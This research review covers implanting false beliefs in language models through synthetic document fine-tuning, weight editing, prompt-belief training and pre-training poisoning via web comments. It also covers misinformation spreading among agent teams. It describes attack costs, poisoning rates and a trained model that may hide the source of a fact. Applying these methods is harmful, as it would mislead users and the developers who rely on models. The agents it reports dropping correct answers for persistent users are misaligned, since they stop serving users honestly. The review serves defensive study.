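- Prompting: Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Editing: AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME, changed the weights of one layer to fit a list of short false statements.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF): the model trained on thousands of invented documents that treat the falsehood as true.

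One of the false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For SDF, the researchers first described a world in which this was true. They then used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, for about $80. Finally, they trained Llama to predict this text, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

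### Distant inferences

If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, the belief should affect its answers to questions that don't mention it. Researchers tested this by asking for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

Prompted models and SDF models generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, but edited models mostly didn't. Document variety mattered for SDF. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for distantly related ones.

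However, a model can mention a falsehood without reasoning from it. Another implanted falsehood was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of certain finance programmes, the SDF model discussed the invented research at length, but then simply multiplied the number of programmes by enrolment and fees, without directly using that research. SDF also makes models bring up the implanted subject more often, so a judge may sometimes have mistaken these mentions for reasoning.

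### Challenge and self-scrutiny

The researchers next told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This had little effect on SDF models, but many prompted models abandoned the falsehood.

One implanted falsehood was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had actually rejected it. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed with 52% of the vote. The prompted and edited models both answered that it had failed, and the prompted model also gave the amendment's real name instead of the invented one.

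SDF models kept most of their false beliefs through a four-turn debate with Claude Sonnet 4. The challenge was weak, at least in the Kansas example, because the challenger argued that such a narrow win could not have had such rapid legal effects but never told the model that the amendment had lost.

Contrary evidence weakened belief in the falsehood much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. But a false account from the same search also persuaded the original model, which knew the truth. The change therefore mostly reflects how readily models trust search results. The search also doesn't alter the model's weights, so the falsehood would probably return in the next conversation.

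To check whether SDF models were only pretending to believe the falsehood, the researchers asked questions where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend often stopped pretending. SDF models were more likely to keep giving the false answer, except on the least plausible falsehoods.

More time to think didn't help the model reject the implanted falsehood. The researchers used SDF on Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens about possible contradictions. It gave up the false belief in at most 10% of attempts. In one attempt, it recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

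Even so, the cake fact belongs to the group that held up worst, which the researchers call egregious because its claims conflict with basic knowledge. The group also includes the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. An SDF model used this law to solve physics problems, but said it was false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a passage that stated it.

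### Representations inside the network

The third test looks for belief in a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in this activity by a weight and adds up the results. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects, then applied it to pairs of answers, such as 350°F and 450°F. A falsehood passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

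Most facts passed the probe with both prompting and SDF, and egregious ones were again the main exception. The probe therefore gives similar results for prompted falsehoods, which a model may drop when questioned, and trained ones, which it usually keeps.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, holding out one subject at a time for testing. The probes missed the false facts about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. They detected all the others, including egregious ones like the one about cakes.

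The probe's detection of an implanted falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe seems to have relied partly on related features. Escaping detection can also be weak evidence that a falsehood replaced a true belief, because a model has no contrary knowledge of events after its training. The researchers' list of falsehoods also included a real event, the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers.

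Across the tests, SDF worked better on more plausible falsehoods, meaning those to which the original model gave a higher probability. This probability explained around 60% of the variation on most measures. Larger models were no harder to deceive, and some were easier.

Warnings in the training text gave little protection. When every document began with a notice that its contents were false, belief fell only for egregiously false claims. The models could recognise the notice when asked, but they still learned the claim. A developer who keeps debunked claims in the training data with a warning attached may therefore still teach them to the model.

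### Training a model to believe its prompt

Models usually hold prompted falsehoods only shallowly, but training can change how a model treats them. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) describes an attempt to build one model that would believe whatever its prompt stated. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each falsehood, so testing many of them is slow.

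In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B on documents about 1,025 facts, putting a tag that stated the relevant fact before each document. After training, they put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model related questions. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

Across runs with different numbers of facts, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. But an appendix gives only 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000 for answers that don't cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include answers that do.

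On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that had learned the same falsehood through SDF. It did worse on practical tasks, where it often named the prompt as its source, and when someone contradicted it. In one test, a user disputed the falsehood twice, citing authoritative references the second time. The trained model kept to the falsehood in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

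Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. The training rewarded answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt, so the model may partly have learned to hide where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger warn of this because the reward is almost the same as their measure of belief.

They therefore also looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that its internal activity is pushing it towards. At each position they took the ten strongest words and counted those such as "false" and "mistaken". These are the average counts just after the model had read the tag:

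| Model | Fact in the tag | Words about falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model seems to detect that the claim is false, while the model trained to believe the tag doesn't. Some of this difference may be a general loss of scepticism, because training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34.

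In both studies, a falsehood in an ordinary prompt rarely survived a challenge, but their measurements of the model's internal state conflict. Slocum and colleagues' first probe classified most prompted falsehoods as true, whereas the Jacobian lens suggests that the original model recognises them as false. The studies used different models and instruments. Slocum and colleagues also chose the most persuasive of 20 long prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger usually gave a single sentence. Nobody has yet applied both instruments to the same model and prompt, so either the instrument or the prompt could explain the difference.

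It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. After training, Qwen3.6 27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt. It mostly followed the tag openly, which the researchers don't count as belief.

An attacker who distributes a model could in principle train it this way once and supply the falsehoods later, through anything that can write to the tag. An attacker who uses only ordinary prompts can't do this, because they cannot change how the model treats its prompt.

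SDF made models more likely to believe in things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including minerals and rivers that the researchers had made up. The original model gave the invented ones an average probability of 0.8% of being real. SDF models gave them 34%, although each had learned only one false fact. The model trained to believe the tag gave them 12%. A platform could include such questions when it tests new agents, without guessing which fact an attacker has planted.

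### How quickly beliefs change during further training

Developers often update a model by continuing its pre-training on recent text, which may contain false claims. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, simulated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote true and false versions of 52 facts in many styles, for example that the fastest animal is the cheetah or the tiger. Their measure of belief is

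ΔLL = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.2, ΔLL is log 3, or 1.1. A negative value means that the model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. This rose to between 27% and 33% with equal amounts of true and false text, and to above 55% with 90% or more false text. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for 50% to 100% false text, which doesn't match these results.) The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones instead of becoming unsure.

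These shares are extreme because the training text contained only the 52 facts. An attacker could hardly write half of all new text on a popular subject, but might easily do so on an obscure one.

Beliefs tended to flip suddenly after a long period without visible change. When all the text was false, the shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but its settings allow 1,024 tokens per step, or about a million in total. Even a million is only about 20,000 tokens per fact, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed one to five million, though for larger models and with harder tests.

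The change may seem sudden partly because of how it is measured. Suppose ΔLL starts at 2.0 and falls steadily by 0.3 every 100 steps. It is still 0.2 after 600 steps and reaches −0.1 after 700, so a count of right and wrong preferences would not change until after step 600. Many facts could flip together without any sudden change inside the model if they started with similar margins.

Churina and colleagues conclude that the falsehoods replaced the model's internal knowledge, but some of their evidence fits a shallower change. For the question about the fastest animal, the model's internal activity favoured "cheetah" up to layer 26 and switched only after that. Copying activity from an unpoisoned model into one layer of the poisoned model restored up to 56.8% of the true answers. This shows that the rest of the poisoned network could still produce true answers, but not that the poisoned model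 had kept them, because the copied activity came from another model.

The false beliefs also carry over to other languages less well than those from SDF. In Russian, the poisoned models often gave unclear answers instead of the false one. SDF models gave the false answer about as often in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and Korean as in English, although their training documents were all in English.

Early in training, the poisoned models could defend a false answer coherently, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, their explanations broke down into repetition, and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. An attacker who trained a model for this long would risk visibly damaging it.

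This experiment measures how quickly a model can adopt a false belief. To find out how long the belief lasts, researchers have to follow the poisoned training with clean training.

### Falsehoods planted in pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) for models they trained from scratch, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, about 100 million of 100 billion tokens, and had no influence over later training.

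For the attack on beliefs, the researchers wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. The poisoned text consisted of conversations in which an assistant always favoured the attacker's answer. They then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, training them first on example answers and then with DPO, using only clean data.

The planted preferences were still measurable after both stages. In one reply, the 7B model stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. DPO probably left the falsehood in place because its preference pairs trained the model to be helpful and safe, and few if any concerned the sizes of states. Unlike a backdoor, the false answer needs no trigger, so it can reach any user who asks about the subject.

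However, "measurable" is a fairly weak standard. The researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one for each side, and counted the attack as persistent if the poisoned models still differed from clean ones. A model could meet this standard even if it rarely stated the falsehood in its own words.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how an attacker could get such text into the data. Their study, from July 2026, considers automated comments on public web pages. They estimated the chance of success in three steps, replacing comments in saved copies of pages so as not to post anything on real sites:

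- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments were still there after software had extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the pages with these comments passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned pages were enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the final data, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages.

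Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of web pages is more than Wikipedia's share of one large training set. But an attacker would have to try to comment on every page to reach that share. Graf and colleagues' comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, so most of the text on a poisoned page would be harmless. Poisoning 0.13% of pages therefore adds much less poison than poisoning 0.1% of tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did.

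Graf and colleagues trained a series of small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong across model sizes. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a planted preference, though the result is consistent with the earlier study because a small remainder is still measurable. A preference between two companies may also be easier to change than a claim about the size of Texas.

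Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. Such rewriting removed the poison meant to make models produce gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the false claims meant to change beliefs, because those claims look like ordinary content.

### The depth of DPO and ROME attacks

Nobody seems to have published results from all three depth tests for a fact planted with ROME or DPO. AlphaEdit is the closest substitute for ROME, and its poor results suggest that ROME's edits are shallow too. But they may understate how deep ROME's edits go, because Slocum and colleagues tried to implant whole stories, which they had to break into many short statements, while an attacker using ROME usually wants to change one simple fact.

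Studies of ROME itself also suggest that models hold planted beliefs shallowly. In tests by Mao and colleagues, planted facts rarely changed conclusions several reasoning steps away. Ju and colleagues edited three models in 2024, and two of them gave the false answer much less often after a group chat.

The user-rating experiments are better evidence about preference training than that attack, in which DPO did not plant the falsehood. Models in those experiments seldom stated the false facts in open-ended answers, so the facts are unlikely to affect inferences about distantly related topics.

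Training on conversations can still implant a belief deeply. Slocum and colleagues replaced their documents with invented chats, and these worked as well if the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's words. The method also worked on GPT-4.1. An attacker with thousands of varied conversations might implant a belief more deeply through preference training than the rating experiments did, but this is untested.

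It is also unclear how long such changes would last. A change to the weights doesn't fade with time, but later training might remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that a falsehood can survive clean DPO, though they planted it with up to 100 million tokens of text rather than a single edit. Later training isn't a concern for Ju and colleagues' attacker, because nobody else can retrain the attacker's own agent. It would matter if the attacker published the edited model and other developers fine-tuned it for their own agents.

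## Honest disagreement among agents, and how attacks differ from it

Teams of agents can pick up false beliefs without an attacker. An agent may have learned a mistake in training, read an outdated document or believed a user who was wrong. If such errors behave like planted ones, attack studies also show how ordinary teams fail, and the same defences may work for both. The view that honest and planted errors behave differently comes mainly from the 2025 coding study by Ju and colleagues.

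### A programming team with one mistaken coder

The team has a project manager, three coders and an executor. The manager interprets the task and coordinates the discussion, the coders write the program together, and the executor saves it and runs it in an isolated test environment. Normally all five agents run on the same small model.

The tasks come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. For each exercise, the researchers picked a fact that the standard solution uses, invented a false version, and planted it in one coder. They did this with ROME, MEND and IKE. MEND uses a separately trained network to calculate a change to the weights. IKE puts the false fact in the coder's context without changing the weights. The table shows the share of attempts in which the team's program worked.

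| Team | No planted error | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 29.9% | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| InternLM 7B | 5.0% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Each team made 820 attempts, five per exercise, so one percentage point is about eight programs, and differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers see a noticeable decline for InternLM, but this is a drop from 41 working programs to 29 with IKE. With ROME there were 44.

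The error messages also show that the false fact rarely did damage. In Python, calling a function that doesn't exist, such as distinct(), causes a name error, and calling a method that a list doesn't have causes an attribute error. The Llama team averaged 8.6 name errors per pass through the 164 exercises without a planted fact and between 8.4 and 10.6 with one. Its attribute errors rose from none to about one. The largest increase was in InternLM's name errors, from 10.8 to 14.6.

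Planting an error with IKE may even have helped the Llama team. With four coders, the team succeeded 28.6% of the time without a planted error and 31.5% with one, and with five coders the figures were 21.3% and 26.3%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the false statement reminds the team that the task needs a particular method. This is plausible, because a coder who reads that distinct() removes duplicates also learns that removing duplicates is part of the solution. The experiment therefore mixes a falsehood with a true hint, and a fairer comparison would give another team the same hint with the correct function.

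### How much the team repairs

Ju and colleagues attribute the team's resilience to self-repair, in which the team finds a solution that doesn't need the disputed fact. In one exercise, the program had to calculate a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous four, and one coder had read, wrongly, that the method for adding an item to a list is add() instead of append(). A Qwen team used append() in all five attempts without this error, but avoided append() in three of five when the error was present. One of these three programs kept only the latest four numbers and rebuilt that list at every step. It is correct and uses less memory than the original.

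Across all the exercises, the effect was small. Planting an error raised the share of programs that avoided the fact from 61.6% to between 63.1% and 64.8% for Qwen teams, and from 78.2% to between 81.3% and 83.8% for InternLM teams. Most programs therefore did not use the "task-critical" fact even without a planted error.

Detours also can't explain why the remaining programs worked. About 38% of the Qwen team's programs used the fact before the edit, and about 35% still did after ROME. If these programs normally succeed as often as the others, and the error had made them all fail, the team's success rate would have fallen by roughly 25 points, but it fell by only half a point. Nearly all of these programs must have contained the correct function, even though one coder had supposedly learned the wrong one.

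There are two likely reasons. The other two coders still knew the right function and could write that part of the program or correct it. The edited coder may also have written the right function itself. ROME changed that coder's answer to a question such as which function removes duplicates from a list, but such edits often fail when someone merely rewords the question, and writing a program is a much bigger change. The study measures only the finished programs, so it doesn't show how often the coder still held the false belief while it worked.

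### What happens with more false facts

The researchers then planted five or ten false facts for each exercise to block more workarounds. They tested teams of Llama agents and recorded how often a team produced any program and how often the program worked.

| False facts | ROME: program produced | ROME: program worked | IKE: program produced | IKE: program worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 29.9% | 98.8% | 31.2% |
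| 5 | 96.7% | 29.2% | 98.3% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 28.4% | 97.4% | 29.1% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a limit, after which the team's performance collapses, but the collapse occurred only with ROME. Ten false facts in the coder's context hardly affected the team, so the number of false facts can't be the whole cause. More probably, ten changes to the same layer damaged the coder's general ability to work with the team.

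The share of working programs is also surprising. The paper defines it as a share of all attempts, including those that produced no program. By that definition, 46% of the programs the team produced would have worked after ten ROME edits, compared with 30% after one. Perhaps the team failed to produce programs mainly for exercises it would have got wrong anyway. If the share instead covers only the programs produced, then about 18% of all attempts succeeded after ten edits, and the damage was much greater than the table suggests.

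### Teams of different models

Ju and colleagues argue that some disagreement is good for a team. When they replaced two of the three Llama coders with a Qwen and an InternLM coder, the success rate rose from 30.7% to 46.8%. With three rounds of discussion instead of one, the mixed team succeeded 64.7% of the time and the all-Llama team 42.4%.

The improvement may have come from better programming rather than disagreement. A team made up entirely of Qwen agents succeeds 71.5% of the time, so the change gave the Llama team a much better programmer. The mixed team did beat the average of the three single-model teams, which is about 36%, but it could do so just by using the Qwen coder's program more often than the other coders' programs. Adding weaker coders to a Qwen team modestly lowered its success rate. Isolating the effect of disagreement would require mixing models that are equally good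 but know different things.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debate between models of different ability, none of them an attacker, sometimes lowered accuracy over time, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often gave up correct answers after reading the others' reasoning, because they tended to agree rather than challenge a peer.

### Why attacks seemed more harmful

Ju and colleagues offer two explanations for why earlier attack studies found more harm. One is that attackers enforce the false belief through a prompt or DPO. The other is that those studies mostly used questions with only one path to the answer, whereas a programmer can work around a missing function.

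Their own 2024 attack on groups of chatting agents is the best case for comparison:

| | Attack study, 2024 | Coding study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers planted the falsehood | ROME | ROME, MEND or IKE |
| Training in persuasion | DPO | None |
| False facts at a time | One | Usually one, up to ten |
| Unaltered agents | Four | Two coders, the manager and the executor |
| Task | Discuss the disputed fact | Write a program that may need the fact |
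| Harm | Other agents give the false answer | The program fails its tests |

Both studies used ROME, so the editing method can't explain the gap. The number of false facts can't explain it either, because the attack caused harm with one and the coding team withstood five. The studies do differ in their use of DPO, but it added little to the attack on two of the three models. The platform wrote all the prompts in the 2024 study, so they included no instruction to insist on the falsehood. The enforcement explanation is therefore weak for this pair of studies. It fits better where an attacker tells an agent to defend a wrong answer whatever the others say.

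This leaves the task and the way the researchers measured harm. If an agent discussing which sport Kenny Lofton played accepts the falsehood, it can't answer correctly, and the study counts it as deceived. A coder, however, could come to believe in distinct() while its team still produces a program that passes every test.

*AgentCollabBench* addresses this problem. Some of its 900 tasks in software and data engineering test whether a falsehood spreads among well-meaning agents through consensus. The paper warns that evaluations based only on outcomes miss failures along the way when a team's final output looks correct. The coding study's success rates have this weakness.

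*When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much the path matters. The paper is an October 2025 revision of the coding study, with a new title and more tasks. Besides programming, the teams answered questions from CounterFact, one of the datasets in the 2024 attack, and from MQuAKE-CF, where an answer depends on a chain of facts. Planted errors substantially reduced success on these questions but had only a limited effect on programming. In the recorded discussions, teams often bypassed the false fact when programming but rarely when answering questions.

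The first version reported that task-critical conflicts had "surprisingly little to no impact" on teams. The revision limits this finding to tasks with several solutions. The revision also supports the single-path explanation over the enforcement one, because the harm appeared without an attacker or any training in persuasion.

An attacker can still make a team fail at a task that has several solutions. When Li and colleagues tested ARGUS, false arguments cut teams' success by about 20 percentage points, although many of the tasks presumably had more than one solution. The attackers wrote their arguments to serve a particular goal, whereas the coding study drew its errors at random from the facts in the standard solution. An attacker who understands the task can choose a falsehood that is hard to work around.

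### Agents that are misinformed but honest

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* studies groups in which no agent tries to deceive another. Three agents discuss a question for up to five turns, and one, two or all of them have first read a short false passage, presented as extra information. At the end, the group either votes or adopts the last speaker's answer, a rule the researchers call consensus.

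They compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, without any discussion and with the same number of misinformed agents. These are the accuracies of GLM-4.7-Flash on questions of moral judgement:

| Misinformed agents | Vote without discussion | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| One of three | 85.1% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
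| Two of three | 38.6% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| All three | 20.2% | 44.2% | 48.2% |

With one misinformed agent, the debating group lost 9.9 points with voting and 17.2 with consensus. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B also lost more with consensus (23.7 and 24.3 points) than with voting (9.7 and 15.5). Without discussion, GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 3.5 points, because the two other agents outvoted the misinformed one. Discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them. Once most of the group was misinformed, discussion helped, because it gave the agents a chance to notice that something was wrong.

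These losses are close to a worst case. The researchers used only the 114 of 379 questions where two judge models agreed that the passage contradicted the right answer and supported the wrong one. On the study's two-option tasks, other passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by a third to a seventh as much.

The misinformed agents weren't especially persuasive. On the moral questions, an agent that disagreed with a misinformed one switched to its answer by the next turn in 20% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 50% when it disagreed with an uninformed peer. This is partly because the uninformed peer was usually right. The misinformed agent had more influence overall because it disagreed with the others much more often.

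Its place in the speaking order also mattered. Across all the tasks, agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Consensus makes this worse because a misinformed last speaker decides the group's answer.

Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, warning that the extra information might be unreliable, reduced the harm. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. A separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because the other agents had already stated their answers.

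This warning applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive the agents. The study doesn't cleanly separate the two cases, because the agents were honest but read passages that a language model wrote specifically to point to a wrong answer.

### Mistaken users and outdated records

Lyu and colleagues tested what single agents do when a customer or a record is wrong. Their benchmark, KC-Bench, has 238 tasks in three settings. In 71 tasks, a user states a false fact about the world. In 93, an online shop's customer gives details that don't match the account. In 74, a personal assistant finds both a current and an outdated record, and the user asks for the outdated one. An agent succeeds if it points out the conflict and doesn't reveal or change protected information. The figures below come from human reviewers' checks.

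| Model | False fact from user | Mismatched identity | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8% | 12% | 23% |

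No model did well in all three settings. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at handling outdated records and the worst at correcting users. Resistance to false information therefore isn't a single trait that a developer can measure with one test. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

The agents had instructions to correct false premises before using a tool, but the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded on only seven of 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures. Agents began to reason correctly only when the user sounded less certain, which suggests that they knew the right answer but deferred to the user.

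In the shop, it made no difference whether the false name resembled the real one at all. Lyu and colleagues recommend that ordinary software, not the model, check a customer's identity before the agent can see private data.

Agents also gave up correct conclusions they had already reached. In one of the assistant tasks, the records listed a working phone number and another marked as no longer in use. Some models, including GPT-5.1, first recognised that the old number had expired, but used it after the user kept insisting on it. A user who is mistaken but persistent can thus have much the same effect as a persuasive attacker.

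### Where to draw the line

By definition, an attack differs from a mistake in its intent, but the agents in a team can't see intent. They see only messages, documents and records, and the same false sentence can come from a liar or from someone who believes it. An agent may also honestly pass on a lie from a dishonest source. For example, an assistant that recommends a non-existent wristband because of planted articles isn't trying to deceive anyone, although the people who planted them were.

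An agent often doesn't need to know someone's intent. In KC-Bench's shop, a customer whose name doesn't match the account may have recently changed their name, or may be trying to get into someone else's account. Either way, the agent should ask for more proof before revealing anything. Guessing at intent can also mislead. Li and colleagues' defence first infers what the misinformation is meant to achieve, but a language model could probably suggest an aim for an innocent mistake too.

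Persistence, the feature that Ju and colleagues emphasised, does not reliably distinguish attacked agents from honest ones. A defender can measure it by repeating a question in private over several rounds, but honest agents also keep wrong answers. In debates between five agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Attacked agents do not always persist either. Two of the three models in the 2024 attack gave the planted answer far less often after talking to the others.

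A falsehood can also persist in a group after the attacker has gone, as invented claims did in Yu and colleagues' simulated network. When asked outside the network, ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds inside it, acceptance ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3 32B, with 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5. Whenever an honest agent accepted a claim, the software had it publish a supporting article, which the others could then find by searching. Once the attacker had left, only honest agents were still spreading the claim, so an observer who joined then would see only a shared mistake.

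An agent trained to persuade can be partly recognized because it tends to write long, confident messages with a lot of evidence, but a good expert does too. A monitor looking for trained insiders in debates accused someone in a fifth of the debates that had none. Attacks also worked without this skill when the agents were only told to be stubborn. None of these studies gives the same falsehood to an honest agent and a malicious one in otherwise identical teams, which would show how much the attacker's persuasion adds.

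Openness to correction looks more promising, since an honest agent should change its mind when someone shows it good evidence, but in practice many don't. According to *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, models explicitly told to correct misinformation in mathematics problems did so less than half of the time, even though they knew the right information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) notes that models judging a debate often side with the majority even when the minority has better support, so an agent with a valid correction may fail to convince them.

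Victims of an attack, on the other hand, can be quite open to correction. In the network of Yu and colleagues, 84.4% of the honest Qwen3 8B agents accepted the invented claims if nobody intervened after the promoter left. Articles refuting the claims reduced this share to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, reduced it only to 79.7%. An agent's response to correction is better evidence of where the falsehood is stored than of who put it there, because agents tend to give up a claim in their prompt more easily than one they learned from thousands of training documents.

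An attacker's choice of target is harder to disguise. Honest mistakes occur where a model's knowledge is weak, while an attacker picks a subject that matters to them and often a well-connected agent to spread the false belief. A single conversation rarely reveals this difference, but someone with records of many conversations could check whether the errors favour a particular company, or whether unaltered copies of the same model ever make them.

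The value of such a check depends on how common attacks are. Take the discussions that Huang and colleagues ran, where 0.6% of unaltered agents finished on the false answer without an attacker and 44.8% with one. Suppose that one discussion in 1,000 contains an attacker, and that someone sees an unaltered agent finish on this answer. The probability that an attacker was present is then

0.001 × 0.448 / (0.001 × 0.448 + 0.999 × 0.006) = 0.07

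When attackers are rare enough, even an answer that is 75 times as common under attack is most likely an honest mistake. If one discussion in ten contains an attacker, the probability of an attack given the same answer is 89%. Experiments described as benign don't help to estimate these rates, because the researchers chose the errors much as an attacker would, by planting facts that the standard solution uses or keeping only the passages that judges found misleading. Ordinary mistakes are probably less harmful on average than these selected errors.

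The clearest practical difference between an attacker and a mistaken agent is that an attacker can respond to a defence. The attacker that exploited the warm-up questions for trust scores did this, whereas a mistaken agent would not have changed its behaviour. An owner can therefore test a defence against honest errors on a sample of typical errors, but a test of protection from attackers must include an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it.
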